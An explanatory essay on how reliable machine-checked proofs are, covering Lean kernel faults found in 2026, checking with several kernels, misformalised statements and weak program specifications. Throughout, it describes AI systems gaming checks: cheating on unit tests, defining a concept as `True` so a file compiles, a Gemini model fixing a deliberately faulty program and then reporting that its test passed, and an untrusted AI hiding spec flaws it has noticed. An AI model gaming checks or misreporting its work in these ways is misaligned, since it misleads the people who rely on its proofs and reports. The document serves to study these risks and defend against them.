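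Proofs of this size can be hard to check even by machine. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger ran the code in a sandbox, in case it deleted files, but the check soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the blogger a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the check succeeded.

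Nobody has measured how often kernels accept natural errors, but the rate is probably very close to zero. Such an error would have to trigger a kernel fault by accident, and most of the faults found in 2026 need deliberately constructed input. The Collatz fault, for example, could be reached only by a program that sent a definition straight to the kernel, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source code would have rejected the definition.

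OpenAI's October collection of mathematics papers offers a little evidence too. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI had retracted by mid-November all came without it. If Lean code made no difference, all three would lack it by chance about one time in six. The three papers also shared a sign error, so they may count as only one independent case.

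A proof about software covers only the properties that somebody stated. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original data. An April 2026 stress test reported on kirancodes.me still found faults involving code and properties that the proofs did not cover.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no exception.

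On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, the word Lean users write in place of a missing step. Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers. The short proof didn't involve the Collatz conjecture, so the fault had to be in the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

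Lean's chief architect, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof relied on two unrelated faults. When the official kernel processed one complicated kind of data type, it failed to check an argument that the definition never used. In the earlier example, this would be like accepting `h p` without checking what p was. This was a programming mistake, and the logic the kernel was meant to apply was sound.

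Nanoda's kernel did check the argument, but it lacked a check on a name. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and the developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. The argument that Lean skipped in the false proof contained something that the old version of nanoda would wrongly accept. The updated version would have rejected the proof.

Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's kernels, suggested another explanation, that people had only recently gained access to models strong enough to find such a fault.

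Comparator could not stop the false proof by itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the fault could be exploited through Comparator because it relied on the official kernel to check the exported proof. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a fault in each of two programs. That is true, but a second kernel protects much less against a deliberate cheat than against random errors. A cheat can look for faults in the two programs that the same false proof can exploit, and needs only one such proof.

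### Other faults found in 2026

People using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven faults in Rocq and several in Lean and related software. The table lists five faults in Lean itself, including the one behind the Collatz proof, and each allowed a proof of `False`.

| Fixed in Lean | Kind of fault | Found by | How other checks fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check for stray variables in one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
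| 28 July | Missing check on an unused argument | Ramana Kumar with AI assistance | Comparator was affected, and an old nanoda accepted the proof because of a second fault |
| 21 August | Result of a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| 21 August | Missing check on whether an expression was a statement | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda accepted the false proof |
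| 21 August | Memory corruption when a counter overflowed | OpenAI's internal models | nanoda was not affected |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that Hulin's fault can be exploited only if a malicious program is running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fourth fault in the table is more worrying because nanoda shared it, though the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) states that lean4lean probably did not.

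Between the Collatz fix and the August ones, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and the search led to six corrections. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the six mistakes as soundness faults and a fourth as a possible one. Only one of these affected Comparator users, and nanoda caught all six.

A small kernel also depends on a larger body of software: a compiler, a memory manager and a library for arithmetic with large numbers. A fault in any of them can lead to a wrong verdict. The counter that overflowed was part of the system that manages memory for all Lean programs. Lean's developers also stopped supporting older versions of the arithmetic library, because known bugs in them could give wrong results in rare cases.

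Some faults arise only when a user chooses to trust more than the kernel. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove the theorem. Lean's mathematical definition of one low-level text operation gave a different result from its compiled code, and the "proof" used this disagreement to derive a contradiction. The "proof" needed an option that lets compiled code settle a step. That option added an axiom, which was clearly visible in Lean's list of the axioms the proof depends on. Comparator could reject such a proof without running another kernel.

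### Bug-hunting and cheating

The people who reported these faults were mostly looking for them, so the false proofs that resulted are planted errors. OpenAI ran a cybersecurity model on the kernel, Trail of Bits was testing a new way to review code with GPT-5.6, and Kumar's proof was a demonstration.

These cases are not evidence that AI models exploit a proof checker's kernel while doing ordinary work, and Breitner has seen no agent do so unprompted. By contrast, leading models have often cheated on unit tests without being asked. One likely reason is that exploiting a kernel takes detailed knowledge of how it represents definitions, while special-casing a test input with `if n == 99` takes no skill.

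The difficulty of exploiting kernel faults may not protect kernels for long. After Selsam reported the comparison fault in the table, an OpenAI agent produced two different exploits for it. Developers also train models on Lean proofs because they can use the kernel to reward correct ones automatically, and training strengthens any trick that earns a reward. Kernel faults may have done no damage in training so far only because models rarely find them, as was the case with some of the loopholes in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Better models would be more likely to find the faults and exploit them repeatedly.

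It is also unclear whether all of OpenAI's discoveries came from deliberate searches. Critics have suggested that a model may have found some of them while trying to earn rewards for proofs. If so, there is already a recorded example of cheating.

For someone using an untrusted AI, a fault that only the AI knows about is the more serious problem. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz fault within an hour of the report, but they could do so only because Kumar published the false proof and Gopinathan worked out what was wrong with it.

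### More kernels, and kernels with proofs

Lean's developers have made it easier to check a proof with several kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces a command that exports a proof and rechecks it with the official kernel, inside a sandbox. A stricter mode adds four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, instead of giving a wrong answer.

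Con-leche is the first Lean kernel to be proved consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true under an interpretation in set theory. Since `False` isn't true under any interpretation, con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless set theory is inconsistent or the software that runs con-leche has a fault. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

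Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, guards against faults in Lean's own compiler and runtime. Breitner used AI to write the translation, then proved that it follows the same checking method. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so de Moura recommends checking a proof with both con-leche and con-ron.

This arrangement is circular because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. A fault in that kernel could have let through a false proof. This is unlikely to have happened by accident, for the same reasons that natural errors rarely pass, but those reasons do not cover a hostile author. Tegmark and Omohundro would not let an untrusted AI write its own proof checker, and here an AI, Claude, wrote both the checker and the argument for trusting it, under Breitner's supervision. Nobody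 has suggested that Claude planted anything, but anyone planning to use con-leche against an AI they distrust would want checks that Claude had no part in making.

Lean4lean could be one such check. Mario Carneiro has been writing a proof that it follows Lean's logic. When the Collatz fault was discovered, the proof did not yet cover the kind of data type involved, and de Moura expects that completing that part would have exposed the fault. As of October 2026, he expected the whole proof within a few months. The finished proof would also be better evidence about the official kernel than the proof for con-leche is, because lean4lean follows the official design very closely.

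Checking a proof with more kernels also takes more computing. The formal proof of one recent result, the General Courtade–Kumar theorem, has more than 50 million lines, and some Lean users have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura acknowledges that the present method of exporting everything and checking it again doesn't work at that scale. If users run only the fastest kernel on the largest proofs as a result, the proofs that are hardest for people to read will also get the fewest machine checks.

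### Whether the kernel should do less

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Lean's developers have put too much in the kernel. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), which he published on Machine Logic five days after the Collatz proof, contrasts two ways of providing features such as recursive functions and complicated data types.

A proof assistant can support features such as complicated data types and recursive functions by adding rules for them to the kernel, as Lean and Rocq do, or by deriving them as theorems from a few basic principles. Paulson compares the two methods to theft and honest toil, a phrase from Bertrand Russell. Deriving the features takes a great deal of work, but the code that does it stays outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can't produce a contradiction. The Collatz fault was in the kernel's handling of complicated data types, and a number of faults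 in Rocq came from its handling of recursive functions.

Paulson also doubts the value of keeping proof terms for other programs to check. He compares them to a spare car that is towed everywhere and turns out not to work either when the first car breaks down. In his own tradition, only the kernel can create something that the software accepts as a theorem, so there is no need to store the whole proof. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had found a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

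De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the same case. An untrusted author can write compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the rest of Lean can't be relied on to keep bad definitions away from the kernel. Proof terms let a separate program, running on its own, reject those definitions. He therefore also opposes the suggestion that Lean should restrict the programs that files can contain.

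Later evidence supports parts of both arguments. Nanoda has rejected several false proofs that the official kernel accepted, which Paulson did not anticipate in his objection. But people found those faults by searching the official kernel, and used nanoda only to confirm how far each fault reached. Paulson's case for a smaller kernel looks stronger, because missing or faulty checks on data types have repeatedly caused trouble.

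Lean's developers have started to move in that direction. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels, and Breitner has built a tool that translates Lean's data types into more basic ones before checking them. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the tool also catches both exploits that OpenAI's agent built. People who care about soundness above all else can already use a different proof assistant. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4. For the greatest assurance, he recommends Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped write.

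### A wager on the next false proof

In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether an AI-generated false proof would get past both Comparator and the experts. One of them, who works on computer security and formal methods, wins if somebody posts such a proof within a year and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. The proof must attract attention, for example by claiming an important result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining it. It can exploit a fault in Lean or prove a statement that subtly differs from the one intended.

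The first bettor argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on tasks with automatic checks, and that formal proof is the best such task. Reinforcement learning has consistently produced models that cheat, and this bettor sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. People are also bad at spotting hidden tricks in code, and security researchers have learned not to assume that any system is safe. Some attacks exploit the physics of memory chips, which no proof about a kernel covers.

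The second bettor writes and reviews Lean programs for a living, and agrees with much of this. He expects more faults to emerge and some model to exploit them, but doubts the result could withstand 48 hours of inspection. A proof that exploits a kernel fault has to exist as exported data, which experts can load safely and examine in many ways. A trick that passes the kernel's check will often fail one of the other examinations. For example, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code and runs it through Lean, Lean reports an error.

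He adds that the commands needed to interfere with Lean are distinctive, so a text search can often find them, and that Lean has a limited number of places to hide something. His main worry is volume, because experts can read a short proof closely, but a model can produce 100 million lines, in which a small trick would be much harder to find. He also concedes that his argument barely covers misleading statements.

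The Collatz proof doesn't settle the bet. People who examined it could see that it was illegitimate, and producing a short proof of `False` took three days mainly because somebody had to isolate the cause. Everyone was also suspicious from the start because it was a deliberate demonstration about a conjecture that most mathematicians believe. A false proof of something that experts expect to be true would attract less suspicion. Lean users certified the 17-million-line Riemann proof within a day, so they can run the standard checks quickly even on a very large proof, but those checks would not necessarily reveal an unknown fault shared by every kernel.

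Even if the second bettor won, the result would offer limited reassurance to someone using a boxed oracle, because the bet concerns famous claims that experts examine closely. A proof that some obscure program is safe might get no human attention, and its users might run the program within minutes, relying on the kernels alone.

Misleading statements may be the most likely way for a wrong result to pass, because adding kernels does not stop them. In December 2026, Karazoupis submitted a deliberately misstated version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers to the online version of Comparator, and all six of its kernel checks accepted the proof (*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

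## When the checked statement is not the intended one

Even a flawless kernel shows only that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. Somebody still has to make sure that the statement means what its author intended. The exploit that Rute posted in May 2025 takes two lines of Lean, shown here with different names:

```lean
local instance myAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem strange : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
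```

To interpret `+` between two natural numbers, Lean looks up which operation is defined as addition for that type. The first line sets that operation to multiplication, so the second line states that 1 × 0 = 0, which is true. The instruction `rfl` proves an equation by computing both sides and checking that they are equal, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof. But Lean's commands for displaying a theorem still print `1 + 0 = 0`.

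Rute proposed that someone write the statement independently of the proof, test it thoroughly and ideally inspect it in the form the kernel checks. Comparator would reject this proof because `+` still means addition in the trusted file, but it can't detect a mistake in the trusted statement itself.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A misformalisation is a formal statement that doesn't match the intended one. Some come from altered or empty definitions, as in Rute's example. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers used AI to translate published theorems into Lean and at first counted any file that compiled as a success. All five files in the first run were empty. They then required at least one real declaration, and the AI defined "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as `True`. After another fix, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem.

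Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof have a similar weakness. If a problem asks for the largest possible number of some object, the AI has to fill in that number. *h1* (2026) warns that an AI allowed to edit a definition in the statement can make the statement trivial. For example, it could define the answer as "the largest possible number" and then prove that the largest possible number equals itself.

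Other mismatches involve a theorem's hypotheses, the conditions it assumes. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is true whatever it concludes. For instance, a theorem that assumes that some natural number is below 0 can conclude that 2 + 2 = 5, because no such number exists. The contradiction may also appear well before the theorem, since Lean lets authors declare assumptions earlier in a file.

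Leaving out a hypothesis makes a statement cover cases that its author meant to exclude. Before OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, someone had found a counterexample to a formal version with a missing hypothesis. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) gives an AI-written example about groups of matrices that omitted the condition that every matrix has an inverse. Lean's library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore met all the written conditions, although it lacks the identity matrix that a matrix group must contain.

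An author can also add axioms. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, accepts that a proof might reasonably assume an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but estimates that every added axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust. Lean also treats `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing step, as an axiom. In the same discussion, Niels Voss recalls that some published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were false because of a bug in an old version of Lean, which could fill a gap with `sorry` without a warning when one search command failed. Checking Lean's list of the axioms used would have exposed the problem.

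Finally, an AI may prove an easier theorem than the one intended. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, solved Problem 124 in the Erdős collection by proving the statement people had given it, which was weaker than the one Erdős had meant. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), nobody had noticed the error in the statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### How often statements are wrong

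*Beyond Compilation* measured the error rate for AI-written statements. Its agent translated 227 mathematical statements into Lean, using the compiler's error messages to repair its output. Of these, 198 compiled, but a check of their meaning rejected 67. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of those rejections, so at least 27% of the compiled statements were wrong. Seven systems that each made a single attempt had smaller gaps between the share of statements that compiled and the share judged faithful. Repairing code until it compiles can therefore change what the code states.

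*Magenta* (2026) reports a much higher rate for problems from a 2026 school competition. A language model rejected 67% of the AI-written statements that had compiled. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, since human reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* disagreed with 13 of that paper's 67 rejections.

People also make these errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal, which people formalised and reviewed. Several AI audits then found mistakes that the reviewers had missed in 11 of the 50 formal statements. In another seven cases, the original paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team fixed the problems before releasing the dataset, and nobody has reported another since.

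Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, had 3,604 statements and 511 corrections for misformalisation by October 2026. One statement can need several corrections, so these figures don't give an error rate. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) classifies the first 291 corrections. At least 83% of them corrected mistakes in translating an accurately worded problem into Lean.

### Specifications for programs

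Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can give a method a precondition, which its inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which its output must meet. The verifier then tries to prove that every permitted input gives an output that meets the postcondition.

A weak postcondition for a function that returns the largest number in a list might require only that the result is at least 0. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and notes that a function that always returns 0 would pass. A full postcondition requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. The earlier `largest` function, which returns 0 for `[-4, -9]`, meets the second requirement but breaks the first. A proof attempt with both requirements would therefore expose the error that the tests missed.

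A precondition can also exclude too much. *VERINA* (2025) describes an AI-written precondition that required a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct values in a list, although the two could also be equal. A proof with that precondition would not cover the case where they are equal.

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that writes Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of short tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The system had copied its format from an example without postconditions, so the AI was not evading a requirement. Dafny had proved some things about the programs, such as that they would finish running, but for most it had not proved that the answers were right.

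The team's own system requires every program to have a postcondition tied to a specification, which an AI also writes. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs in one set and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. Inadequate specifications are a likely cause, but the failures could also come from faulty tests or from translating the programs out of Dafny.

### The lean-zip case

The main theorem about lean-zip, the AI-built compression library, guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original data. A library that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip's other proofs cover the compression method itself.

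In the April 2026 stress test described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author removed the theorems and documentation before giving the rest to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not know the code was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to try to make it crash. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory faults in the verified code, but had found two bugs elsewhere.

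One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, for which the agents had not proved any theorems. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file. Lean-zip used that number without checking it, so a 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes made the program try to reserve that much memory and crash. A specification for this part could have required the program to check the listed size against the real one.

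The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, computed in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps round to 0 at 2^64. A request for 2^64 − 1 bytes therefore reserved only 23, and the program could then write far past the end of that memory. Better theorems about lean-zip would not have prevented this, because its proofs assume that the runtime works.

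### The Anthropic and Theorem proofs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic made the proofs with the verification company Theorem. Each proof concerns a fuzz harness, a short program that developers had already written to fuzz a library by passing it arbitrary bytes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

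1. Compile the library and its harness into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Combine the compiled program with mathematical models of the processor and operating system, and automatically generate the statement that it never crashes.
3. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, and check it with Rocq's kernel.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, let it patch the library, then generate a new statement and prove that.

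For 239 harnesses, the proofs show that every input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a memory error or failed assertion. They assume a single-threaded program for RISC-V, a type of processor, running under a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the result does not show that the libraries are free of other bugs. Where Claude patched a library, the proof covers only the patched version.

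This is still far stronger than testing. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing would be unlikely to find because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. An AI could cheat by removing everything a program does, which would make it safe, so the developers penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every change.

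Lim and colleagues mainly object that a harness usually calls a library in only one way. They invented a small library that reads data in pieces, with a harness that opens the data, reads once and closes it. The read function limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. With 64 bytes of data, one 40-byte read is safe, but a second 40-byte read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness never reads twice, so a proof that the harness cannot crash would be correct, but ordinary users of the library could still trigger the fault.

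They propose harnesses that turn their input into any permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. A proof about one of these harnesses would cover every program that uses the library properly. Such proofs are harder to write because they must cover sequences of any length, and someone must still work out correctly which calls are permitted.

### Who checks the specification

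Reading a statement can take far less work than reading its proof. This is Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a ≠ 0) (hb : b ≠ 0)
    (hc : c ≠ 0) (hn : 3 ≤ n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude's 13-million-line proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader doesn't have to read those to know what the final theorem states, but does need to check that its three numbers are not 0, that n is at least 3 and that the symbols have their usual meanings.

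Few statements are so simple. A theorem about a more specialised object depends on a definition, which depends on other definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. In December 2025, Formal Conjectures relied on more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that was not yet in Lean's main library.

It also helps if many people are interested in the statement. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarises mathematician Kevin Buzzard's criteria for accepting a prominent machine-checked proof, one of which is that the statement must match a trusted, standard version. Famous conjectures can have such versions. In the discussion that Rute started in December 2025, Timothy Chow argued that an obscure lemma in a new paper is much harder to deal with, because an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version matches the written one.

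How much someone has to read to check a large program's specification depends on how much the specification covers. "This program never crashes" is short, while the proofs for Anthropic and Theorem's harnesses typically run to about 600,000 lines. But anyone relying on such a proof also has to trust the harness and the models of the processor and Linux. A specification of everything a large program should do could be as long as the program, and checking it would be as tiring and error-prone as code review. It would also have to include expectations that nobody had written down, as was the case in many of the SWE-bench tasks.

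An existing program can sometimes supply the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code and generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. People then need to check the tool rather than a separate specification for each piece of code. This works for translations and other changes that should preserve behaviour, but a program that does something new has no earlier version to match.

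### Whether the problem becomes manageable or only moves

Some researchers think checking specifications is manageable. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. Miranda (2026) proposes in *Asking the Right Question* that a program check the answer and a person check the question. A person can write the question before the AI begins, and the question doesn't get longer as the proof does.

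The LessWrong essay *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* argues that people often define something wrongly and accidentally make a proof trivial. For example, a proof that a translated program behaves like the original may assume that the program always finishes, which could make the proof almost useless. An AI may also replace complicated code with a simpler version and verify that instead. The essay describes asking an early Gemini model to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it had passed.

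The essay also discusses how much of the surrounding system a proof should cover. Software depends on the chip it runs on, and a nuclear reactor's controller also depends on how the reactor behaves. Describing the chip or reactor in more detail makes the specification much longer, which creates a new reviewing problem that may be as hard as the old one. Even so, the authors are developing tools for secure AI-written programs, and they consider better ways to write and check specifications one of the main routes to success.

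Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who verify software commercially, take a similar position in *The proof is in the spec*. They welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs, but think the main difficulty is now choosing the right specification and model.

Miranda's division of labour looks workable for a theorem like Fermat's, where the reader has one line to check and a large community has examined the definitions. For large programs, the evidence better supports the essay's view. The 11 mistakes in the Annals statements also show that human review misses errors even in single theorems, and a strong prover makes some of those errors more dangerous. A statement that is too strong is often false, and failed attempts to prove it may reveal the mistake, but if the statement is too weak, the prover may succeed without revealing it. Experts would be suspicious of a surprisingly easy proof of a famous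 conjecture, but an easy proof of a routine program property would not raise suspicion, because nobody expects it to be hard.

AI can also help find these mistakes, as it did with the Annals statements. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AI systems on their problems, partly to expose faulty statements. But an untrusted AI that noticed a weak specification could say nothing and exploit it later, so its failure to report a fault would not be reassuring. One reader of the LessWrong essay writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are accidental.
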